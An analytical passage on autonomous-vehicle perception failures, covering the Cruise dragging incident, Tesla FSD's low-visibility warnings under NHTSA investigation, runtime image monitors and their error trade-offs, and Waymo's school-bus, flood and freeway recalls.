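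Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Her body resisted the car's movement, and one rear wheel's rotation no longer matched the others'. The software treated this mismatch as a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after it hit her. Nothing in the published analysis indicates that the software ever registered a person underneath. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

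Exponent concludes that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the dragging, because the software gave any object other than a vehicle the same post-collision response as a pedestrian. This was a safer design than Uber's, where a change of class could erase the record of a person's movement. The position error did contribute. It was partly due to the sensors, since a lidar cannot measure what is hidden from it, but the side camera had recorded the legs and the software failed to use that information. The information could have been lost in the encoder or in a later stage, and the redacted analysis does not show which.

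### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In meetings that day with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the federal road-safety agency, Cruise planned to show the full video rather than explain what had happened. Quinn Emanuel found that connection problems probably kept the regulators from seeing the video clearly, and that nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. The law firm did not find that Cruise had intentionally misled the regulators, and blamed poor leadership and a misunderstanding of the company's duties. However, it interviewed Cruise's staff but not the regulators.

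The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. According to Cruise, the DMV cited the company's failure to disclose the dragging. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees.

This matters to the safety argument because the company held the logs and the full video, and regulators could not judge the car's behaviour without them. None of it affected how the car drove that night.

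### Were these failures of perception?

An engineer could object that both accidents were failures of engineering and management and offer little evidence about learned representations. In Tempe, Uber's engineers chose to discard past positions and delay braking, and its managers left a distracted operator unsupervised. In San Francisco, a human driver caused the first collision, the map was wrong, and Cruise's engineers had decided that a car should pull over after a side impact.

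In Tempe, Uber's sensors measured the woman's position repeatedly for more than five seconds. A program that simply connected those positions would probably have predicted the collision, however it classified her. She could have been saved without better perception, and that may have been easier.

But perception errors were part of both accidents. Uber's rule for discarding positions does harm only when an object's class changes, and the software changed the class of the woman in Tempe at least seven times in 4.4 seconds. Testing the tracker on objects with steady classes would have missed the problem. Measuring the classifier's accuracy frame by frame would also have missed it, because that doesn't show how each change affected the predicted path. Cruise's rule for side impacts may be reasonable when the impact is on the side, but it became dangerous in San Francisco because the software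 had the wrong position for the woman.

The accidents are weaker evidence that changed conditions caused the perception errors. Uber allowed testing at night, so the Tempe crash happened within the system's operational design domain. Nor can we tell from a log of the classes the system assigned whether its training data contained too few people pushing bicycles in the dark. A person tumbling off another car, as in San Francisco, must be rare in any training data, but the blocked view could also explain the error there. Researchers can separate such causes in a simulator by replaying the same scene with one change, but they can't do this with either accident record.

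Neither system raised a useful alarm before the collision. Uber's alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help the operator. A runtime monitor could have used the unstable classification as a warning by counting the changes and slowing the car when an object kept switching class. Such a monitor might also slow the car for harmless objects, so a developer would have to measure how often that happened.

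Past driving did little to predict either failure. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before the San Francisco accident, the first in which they injured a pedestrian. Those miles could help estimate how often Cruise's cars hit people, but they gave almost no evidence about what a car would do with an injured person underneath it.

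After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the earlier delay. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second person back in each car and limited its tests to 40 km/h. When Uber simulated the accident with newer software, the system classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. The new software differed in both perception and prediction, so the simulation does not show whether either improvement would have been enough by itself.

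## Tesla's camera-only driving system in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Its software should warn the driver when the cameras lose a clear view of the road. In crashes in Tempe and San Francisco, the software gave no useful warning before the car hit someone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency responsible for vehicle recalls, is investigating whether the warnings fail in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, but has not established that the cars have a defect.

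### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

Tesla began switching FSD from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the investigation. At the same time, Tesla developed a degradation detection system to recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated, and sent it to new and existing cars. The system is a runtime monitor in the sense used earlier.

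On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian in reduced visibility. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y. Tesla submitted its crash report to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA does not say that the report prompted the update.

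The agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, when it knew of four such crashes and estimated that 2.4 million cars had FSD (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which is the last step before it either closes a case or pushes for a recall. In the opening document for that analysis, NHTSA counts nine crashes and about 3.2 million cars, and lists six more recent incidents that it still has to analyse.

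NHTSA also narrowed its description of the problem. In 2024, it described a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In 2026, it described a failure to detect that the cameras were degraded and to warn the driver. Dense fog degrades any camera's view, so the alleged defect is now the missing warning. This is the fourth premise of the safety argument set out earlier, that often nothing signals the loss.

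### Late warnings and missing ones

One of the nine crashes killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes with late or missing warnings. In each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

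A rough calculation shows how early a warning has to come. If a driver needs a time r to react and then brakes at a rate a from speed v, the car stops within v·r + v²/(2a). At constant speed the car covers that distance in

T = r + v / (2a),

so the warning must come at least T seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. Take r as 2.5 seconds, the middle of Exponent's range for a driver surprised at night. At 100 km/h and with braking at 5 metres per second squared, T is then about 5.3 seconds, during which the car travels 147 metres. If fog hides a stopped car until it is 60 metres away, a warning triggered by the stopped car comes too late. The system has to react to the fog.

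Tesla estimated that its update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. The estimate gives no reason to think the update would have changed the other six. NHTSA's concerns cover both the original system and the updated one. In March 2026, the agency did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

The count of nine crashes is better treated as a minimum. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all crashes that happened with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period.

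But nobody can calculate from these crashes how often the warnings fail. When a warning comes in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash and no report, so the crashes will largely be cases where the warning failed, even if it works well most of the time. To measure its reliability, NHTSA would need to know how often the cameras were degraded and how often the system then gave a timely alert.

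Tesla relies on drivers to watch the road and notice glare or fog without an alert. It monitors them mainly with a cabin camera that tracks the face and eyes. According to Digital Trends (2026), the owner's manual warns that this monitoring will not activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Many drivers put on sunglasses when the sun is low, so glare could disable the monitoring of the road and of the driver at the same time. In a letter in the same investigation, NHTSA also objected that Tesla was promoting FSD for use by drowsy or otherwise impaired drivers.

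### How a monitor scores unfamiliar images

NHTSA's public documents do not explain how Tesla's detector works. The agency asks for the training data and classification threshold of both a "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and a "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which suggests that both are trained classifiers.

Academic researchers have tested a more general kind of monitor, which measures how much an image differs from the training data. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) built such monitors from large pretrained encoders.

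1. An encoder computes features for every picture in the perception system's training data.
2. A statistical model learns how these features are distributed.
3. During use, the same encoder processes each new picture, and the model gives its features a familiarity score.
4. If the score is below a threshold t, the monitor raises an alarm.

One simple score compares the new features f with m, the average of all the training features:

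c = (f · m) / (‖f‖ ‖m‖).

It equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The average can mislead if the training data contain distinct groups, such as city streets and motorways, since it may resemble neither. Among the more flexible methods is the normalizing flow, a network g that learns to rearrange the training features into a standard normal distribution. The density it assigns to new features is

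p(f) = N(g(f)) · |det J(f)|,

where N is the standard normal density and J is the matrix of g's derivatives, which corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f. A low density means that few training pictures had similar features.

Keser and colleagues trained the monitors on Cityscapes, a collection of ordinary street scenes. They set the threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of other Cityscapes pictures as familiar, then counted how many unfamiliar pictures it also accepted. The table gives these missed warnings for normalizing flows with three of the encoders, including DINOv2 and Grounding DINO, which was also one of the detectors in the Virginia rain tests.

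| Unfamiliar pictures accepted as familiar (%) | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light artificial fog | 36 | 67 | 83 |
| Denser artificial fog | 0 | 21 | 54 |
| Artificial lens flare | 5 | 47 | 80 |
| Real fog | 8 | 4 | 46 |
| Real night | 2 | 23 | 31 |
| Real rain | 35 | 22 | 58 |
| Real snow | 4 | 3 | 28 |

The best monitor caught most of the severe changes but missed over a third of the pictures with light fog and over a third of those with real rain. Some of the light-fog misses may not matter, because light fog may do less harm to perception.

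The results for artificial fog better indicate whether a monitor responds to the fog itself, because Keser and colleagues used a version of Cityscapes with fog added, which kept the streets and cameras the same. The pictures of real bad weather come from another collection, so a monitor might flag them partly because the camera or streets are unfamiliar. This could explain why the CLIP monitor missed only 4% of the pictures with real fog but 21% of those with the denser artificial fog. The benchmark did not include airborne dust, and its only test of glare used artificial lens flare.

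### Missed warnings and false alarms

Every monitor of this kind has to trade missed warnings against false alarms. For a threshold t, the two error rates are

missed(t) = share of degraded images with a score of t or more,

false(t) = share of normal images with a score below t.

Raising t reduces the first and increases the second. The benchmark fixed the false-alarm rate at 5%, which makes it easy to compare monitors but is far too high for a car. At ten images a second, a 5% rate would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. To get down to one an hour, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than one normal image in 36,000. It could also wait for several alarms in a row before warning the driver, but the warning would then come later.

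False alarms are a bigger problem when bad visibility is rare. Suppose 1% of images show fog, and a monitor catches 92% of these, as the Grounding DINO monitor did in real fog, but also wrongly flags 5% of normal images. Out of 10,000 images, it would flag 92 of the 100 foggy ones and 495 of the 9,900 normal ones. About 84% of its alarms would be false, and drivers would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

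Tesla seems to have faced the same trade-off. In 2024 it changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made these changes and for any studies of how they affected drivers. It has also asked about every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including whether the update made the system miss more real cases. Drivers could take alerts more seriously if fewer were needless, but a quieter alert is easier to overlook.

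An alarm for unfamiliar images also predicts errors only loosely. Keser and colleagues applied a monitor to pictures of Indian roads before passing them to a network that labels every pixel, for example as road or car. The network scored 43.6 on all the pictures, 46.9 on the half that the monitor rated most familiar, and 49.4 on the most familiar quarter. This consistent rise supports their conclusion that the monitor identifies inputs likely to cause errors, but the gain is small for a filter that rejects three quarters of the pictures. A car that asked its driver to take over that often would be impractical.

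A monitor that flags unfamiliar images works only if bad conditions are rare in its training data, but Tesla's fleet of millions of cars must record glare from low sun every day. If those recordings were in the training data, the monitor could rate a blinding sun as familiar. Tesla would need a monitor that estimates how far the cameras can see, or whether the perception system is likely to miss something.

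### When the monitor shares the blindness

A monitor that uses the same features as the driving network can miss the same things. If the encoder gives identical features to the two night photographs described earlier, with and without a man on the road, the monitor must score them equally. It then cannot warn about the man without also raising an alarm for the empty road.

Keser and colleagues found some evidence of this problem when they tested several older monitors that read the pixel-labelling network's own output. In the denser artificial fog, three accepted 90% to 99% of the pictures as familiar, while the monitor with the separate Grounding DINO encoder accepted none. The network's output evidently contained little sign that the pictures had changed.

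However, a monitor that shares the network can still detect fog. GradNorm, which measures how strongly the same network's internal weights would respond to an image, missed only 6% of the foggy pictures and none of those with artificial rain, but it missed 94% of the pictures with objects inserted into the scene. The network therefore still contained some information about the fog that the simpler monitors did not use.

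A separate encoder can have the opposite problem if it is very robust. The monitor using DINOv2, the predecessor of the robust DINOv3, was the weakest of the three and missed 80% of the pictures with lens flare, possibly because features that barely change with the weather are useful for driving but leave the monitor little change to detect. This is dangerous only when glare has erased the car ahead from the picture and the features no longer contain it. The benchmark does not test this explanation for the misses, and the encoders also differ in other ways.

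In the additional Tesla crashes that NHTSA describes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead and its detector failed to warn in time. Both failures could have come from an encoder shared by the detector and the driving network, or from separate components that each performed badly on the same poor images. The public documents do not show whether the two share an encoder.

### The dispute over radar

Radar does not depend on light, so it could provide a check on the cameras. If radar detects an object ahead where the cameras show an empty road, the disagreement is a warning. Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, in the same period that it introduced the degradation detection system.

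Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), an article sharply critical of Tesla, reports that the company's engineers tried to persuade chief executive Elon Musk to keep the radar because rain or sun could blind the cameras. It also quotes private messages in which Musk conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone. But he believed that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar added more noise than information, so cameras alone were more likely to be safe. Electrek's writer disputes this and says he pointed Musk to high-definition radars that were already available.

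Musk's argument about noise is stronger than it may look. In information theory, a second sensor can never reduce what an ideal system could know, but a real system may combine the two sensors badly. In an invented example, a car uses a camera and a radar to estimate the distance to an obstacle. The camera's typical error is 1 metre on a clear day and 6 metres in fog, while the radar's is always 2 metres. The errors are independent and average zero.

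| Typical error in metres | Clear day | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Radar alone | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Simple average of the two | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Average weighted by current reliability | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Adding radar through a simple average makes the estimate slightly worse on a clear day, as Musk argued, but nearly halves the error in fog. A developer who tested mostly in clear weather would conclude that radar does harm, even though it helps greatly when visibility is poor.

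The weighted average is better in both conditions, but choosing the weights requires an estimate of how reliable the camera is at that moment. With the best weights for a clear day, the error in fog would be 4.8 metres. Using radar well therefore also depends on detecting degraded vision, which NHTSA suspects Tesla's software does badly. Radar would help with this too, because growing disagreement between the sensors is a sign that one of them has become unreliable.

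Musk has also argued publicly, in remarks quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, that cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution because people drive with eyes and biological neural networks. This argument supports the claim that cameras are enough where people can see well. In fog people see badly too, and a careful driver who notices this slows down. A camera-only car needs to recognize equally well when it cannot see.

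Radar is not a sufficient safeguard either. Uber's car in Tempe had radar, and it still hit a woman its sensors had detected in time.

### Photon counting and the v15 encoder

Tesla has offered two technical improvements, the first of which addresses glare. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company claimed that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation glare causes. The name suggests that the network receives the camera sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed image. Ordinary image processing reduces a scene's range of brightness, so a dark car next to a low sun may end up with almost the same pixel values as the road around it. Skipping that processing could preserve the difference.

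This would be a sound way to reduce glare, but where sunlight exceeds what the sensor can measure, the raw values contain no detail to preserve. Fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the lens, so even a complete solution for glare would leave two of the three conditions in NHTSA's investigation unaddressed. The agency has asked Tesla for a technical description, the test results, and a list of the cars and software versions that have the feature.

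The second improvement is a new encoder in version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began sending to early-access customers on 21 November 2026. According to the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla trained the encoder on millions of internet videos and shares it with its driverless taxis and humanoid robot. The experiments with DINOv3 suggest that this approach is reasonable.

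Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement, but describes it in two ways. The release notes refer to the "critical intervention rate", presumably how often a driver has to take over to avoid danger, while the announcement refers to "25x better handling of safety critical cases". The second could be a result on selected test cases. In the versions Teslarati reproduced, neither statement gives the earlier version used for comparison, the number of miles or the weather.

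Even if the intervention rate did fall 25-fold, to 4% of its old value, driving in poor visibility might be no safer. If fog, glare and dust had caused less than 4% of the old interventions, Tesla could have achieved the whole improvement in other conditions. Drivers also do not intervene in failures they do not notice, so the intervention rate is a poor measure of those failures. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that FSD could no longer handle the conditions.

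The 25-fold figure comes from Tesla, and outsiders had had little time to test it because Musk planned the wide release for December 2026. The Swedish article *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, published by Dagens PS, reports that Teslas had trouble reading speed limits and road signs in earlier tests in Belgium and Denmark. Those tests did not cover fog or glare, and they do not apply to the new encoder. According to the article, Musk acknowledged that the cameras have particular difficulty identifying small animals on dark roads.

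According to the release notes, the cabin camera in Version 15 also works more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses, which could close part of the gap described above. But in the same version, Tesla made driver monitoring less strict in the driving modes that allow higher speeds, where a late warning leaves less room to stop.

A more general defence is Tesla's repeated claim that FSD is safer overall than human driving. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA in June that cites a Reuters investigation and calls the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading. Better statistics would still be little help in judging FSD's safety in glare, fog and dust unless they were broken down by visibility.

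### The evidence that could settle the case

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, contains 24 requests, many with several parts. In several, the agency asks for measurements that the nine crashes cannot provide.

| What NHTSA asked for | What the answer could show |
|---|---|
| Maximum distance for detecting and for classifying objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | Whether the car can stop within the distance it can see |
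| Time from when an obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages | Whether a driver has the several seconds needed to react and brake |
| Correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, with the threshold used | How reliable the detector is |
| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data | Whether Tesla tested the detector in the conditions of the crashes |
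| Conditions that the system cannot recognise | Where the driver must not rely on an alert |

A detection distance in fog, combined with the car's speed, shows whether the system is driving too fast for how far it can see. The maximum distance alone would overstate how far the system can reliably see, so a more useful answer would give a dependable distance like the one Jiang and colleagues measured in Virginia.

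NHTSA also asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by weather. The agency could therefore calculate FSD's poor-visibility crashes per mile driven overall, but not per mile driven in poor visibility. A low overall rate might only mean that fog is rare. NHTSA also excluded conditions that a car can handle itself, such as ordinary rain, with wipers, and darkness, with headlights. A favourable outcome in this case would therefore not show that FSD is safe at night.

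One request concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla gave to NHTSA during the first stage. The agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA now wants the emails, meeting notes, test records and data behind the document, and an explanation of how it relates to later design changes. Electrek considers it almost certain that the document shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss, but this is a guess from the title because the contents are not public. The test records would be the most useful part, particularly if Tesla drove the same roads in the same fog with and without radar.

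The agency also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asked whether each implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post with a video that described its problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight. These statements matter to the safety case because they in effect publicly describe the conditions FSD is designed to handle. A driver who believes them has less reason to take over when fog appears and depends more on the alert.

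### Where the case stands

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, the company asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and the agency extended their deadline to 23 September, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight include the requests about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the details of each crash. The requests for detection distances, time to alert and counts of missed cases kept the August deadline, so the answers to the most informative questions were due first.

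It is unclear whether Tesla met either deadline, and any response might not be public. In a separate NHTSA inquiry into the Cybercab, Tesla's driverless taxi, the company asked the agency to keep its entire response confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. The agency's chief counsel decides on such requests and can require a public version. The only substantial document Tesla left public was a 30-page guide for emergency services, which lists moderate fog among the conditions in which the Cybercab can drive.

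In October 2026, Digital Trends still described EA26002 as an open investigation. NHTSA had neither closed it nor announced a recall.

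## Waymo's recalls and its crash record

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, operates thousands of driverless taxis in American cities. Unlike Tesla's cars, they carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and they drive only in places and conditions that Waymo has approved. Waymo also says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Its fleet is therefore a good test of two replies to the safety argument: that extra sensors and restricted operation make up for imperfect representations, and that a good overall record is what counts.

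### Three kinds of sensor and a limited territory

Lidar and radar can still measure distance when it is too dark for a camera, and radar also works in fog. Combining them with cameras helps more when the sensors fail for different reasons. If a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle once in 10,000. But if one in ten of each sensor's misses has a cause that affects both, such as a truck blocking the view, both will miss about one obstacle in 900.

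The sensors also overlap less than one might expect from their number. Lidar can measure the shape of a school bus, but it is little help in detecting whether the bus's red lights are flashing or in reading a road sign. For those tasks, the car depends mainly on its cameras and the networks that interpret their images.

Waymo classifies its system as Level 4. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that such a system drives without human intervention, but only in specific areas or conditions, and should stop safely by itself if something fails. In May 2026 the cars served ten major cities and provided over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid*. Staff at remote centres can answer queries that a car sends about a confusing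 scene.

Because Waymo owns the whole fleet, a recall usually means sending the cars new software or stopping them from driving in certain conditions. Waymo writes the recall reports that NHTSA publishes, so the explanations in them are the company's own. In its reports on school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo left blank the fields for the cause of the defect and for any warning that can occur, although other parts of the reports give some of the causes.

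### Driving past stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

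Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025. It explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. The feature predates this problem, which began only after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do.

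By this account, the cars detected the buses and began to yield, but the software then misinterpreted the situation and chose the wrong action. A better lidar would not have helped. The fault arose because engineers changed one part of the software and an older part responded badly to its new output, not because the roads had changed. Waymo's cars had completed 100 million miles by July 2025, before the fault existed, so those miles could not have revealed it.

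Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault. It finished updating the cars on 17 November. The Austin school district reported five violations in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the cars involved in November may not have had the update yet, but by Waymo's dates the car on 1 December did.

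### A remote worker's wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up children. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

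In this case the software requested help, as a runtime monitor is meant to do, and the human who responded made the error. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the worker answered "No" or what pictures the worker had. It also leaves open whether the software had detected the flashing lights and was requesting confirmation, or had been unable to determine whether they were flashing.

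A single answer may be too little evidence for driving on. Suppose the software is 90% sure that a bus's signals are active, and remote workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

Waiting delays the car by a few seconds, while driving on could kill a child, so a 16% chance is far too high. A safer design would require stronger evidence for driving on than for staying put. A month before this incident, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo what criteria the car or the remote staff use to decide that a car may proceed.

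### Whether the school-bus fix worked

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026 to assess whether the fix was adequate. The query covers 2,895 cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, and that the agency withheld the total as confidential.

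This shows that the fix did not end the incidents, but they may have become much rarer. Waymo says the fault began to appear in September 2025, so incidents could occur for about two months before the fix and almost a year after it. If there were 40 incidents before the fix and 60 in the 12 months after it, for example, the monthly number would have fallen from 20 to 5. A proper comparison would divide the incidents in each period by the number of stopped buses the cars met. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number in December 2025.

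Incidents after the fix may also have other causes. The update stopped the software from prioritizing traffic flow over waiting for the bus, but it could not prevent a remote worker from giving a wrong answer.

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a car gets a citation only if someone records what it did.

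### Into the floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road in San Antonio with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026), but nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because, on higher-speed roads, the software could slow down for such water instead of stopping.

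The car therefore detected the hazard but did not respond to it properly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) does not say whether the software underestimated the depth or had no rule that required it to stop. Extra sensors help little in judging depth because cameras, lidar and radar all detect mainly the surface of muddy water. A stored map of the road's height could help if the software can also locate the water's surface.

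Waymo responded the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Few safeguards can take effect that quickly across a whole fleet. But Waymo had previously approved its cars for those conditions and restricted them only after one had entered the water.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

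Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. The cameras may never have captured the signs clearly, the encoder may have lost them, or a later stage may have misread them. For the Bay Area cars, the report states that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Anyone outside Waymo therefore cannot tell whether those seven cars had a perception problem, a planning problem or both.

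The recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo updated them between 16 and 29 June with software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car if it may already be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. Waymo's filings list eight from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide.

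On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over cars driving into closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 cars, apparently the entire driverless fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The press accounts attribute the incidents to unusual circumstances, which does not show whether the cars failed to detect the closures or detected them and drove in anyway.

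### A hidden officer and a hidden child

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over intersections where police direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the 8 May 2026 crash behind it. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction.

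The software detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, but stopped following the instruction once the officer was out of view. Uber's software in Tempe had a related fault, as it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. In both cases the car had already collected the information it needed, and a stable representation of each new image would not have been enough without stored information from earlier ones. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

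On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school. The car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked, and the child had minor injuries, according to preliminary NTSB findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). It is unclear whether the software failed at all, and no sensor on the car could have seen through the SUV. NHTSA therefore asks in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) whether the car drove cautiously enough for a school street at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard nearby.

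### How much the safeguards helped

| Problem | Did the car detect the hazard? | Could another sensor have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| School buses before the fix | Yes, it slowed or stopped | No |
| Austin, 12 January | At least suspected it | Unlikely, the worker's answer was wrong |
| Flooded road | Yes | Perhaps, if it could measure depth |
| Phoenix construction zones | Did not recognise the signs | Little, since signs need a camera |
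| Bay Area construction zones | Unclear | Unclear |
| Closed lanes, autumn 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Police hand signals | Yes, then lost sight of the officer | Perhaps, from another viewpoint |
| Santa Monica | Unclear how early | Not from the car's own position |

The table gives little reason to think that more sensors would have prevented most of these problems. The table is also weak evidence that the existing sensors work, because none of the reports lists darkness, glare or fog as a cause, and those are where lidar and radar should help most. Some earlier recalls may be exceptions. They followed low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and thin objects like these are hard for sensors to detect.

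This partly supports the reply about sensors. Lidar and radar help a car locate things its cameras miss, but they do much less to help it interpret a stop arm, a row of cones or a raised hand.

Restricting operation has a better record, because it works even when nobody yet knows the cause of a fault. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. But Waymo has to know which conditions to exclude, and it imposed these restrictions only after its cars had driven into those conditions. Construction zones also appear and move, so Waymo can exclude planned ones on a map more easily than a lane that a crew or the police have just closed. After two rounds of changes, in April and June, Waymo let its cars back onto freeways, and both times they entered closed lanes again.

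### The comparison with human drivers

Even so, a defender of Waymo could point out that its cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do. In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. By May 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo was 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, based on the company's data from 170 million driverless miles. TNW gives the same mileage and factor of 13, but for crashes that cause serious injury or death. Rivers cites a later company claim of 95% fewer serious crashes, which would be a factor of 20.

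The factor of 13 may be right for both kinds of crash, but they are different claims. A car could be very good at avoiding pedestrians and less good at avoiding trucks. Each is a ratio of two rates,

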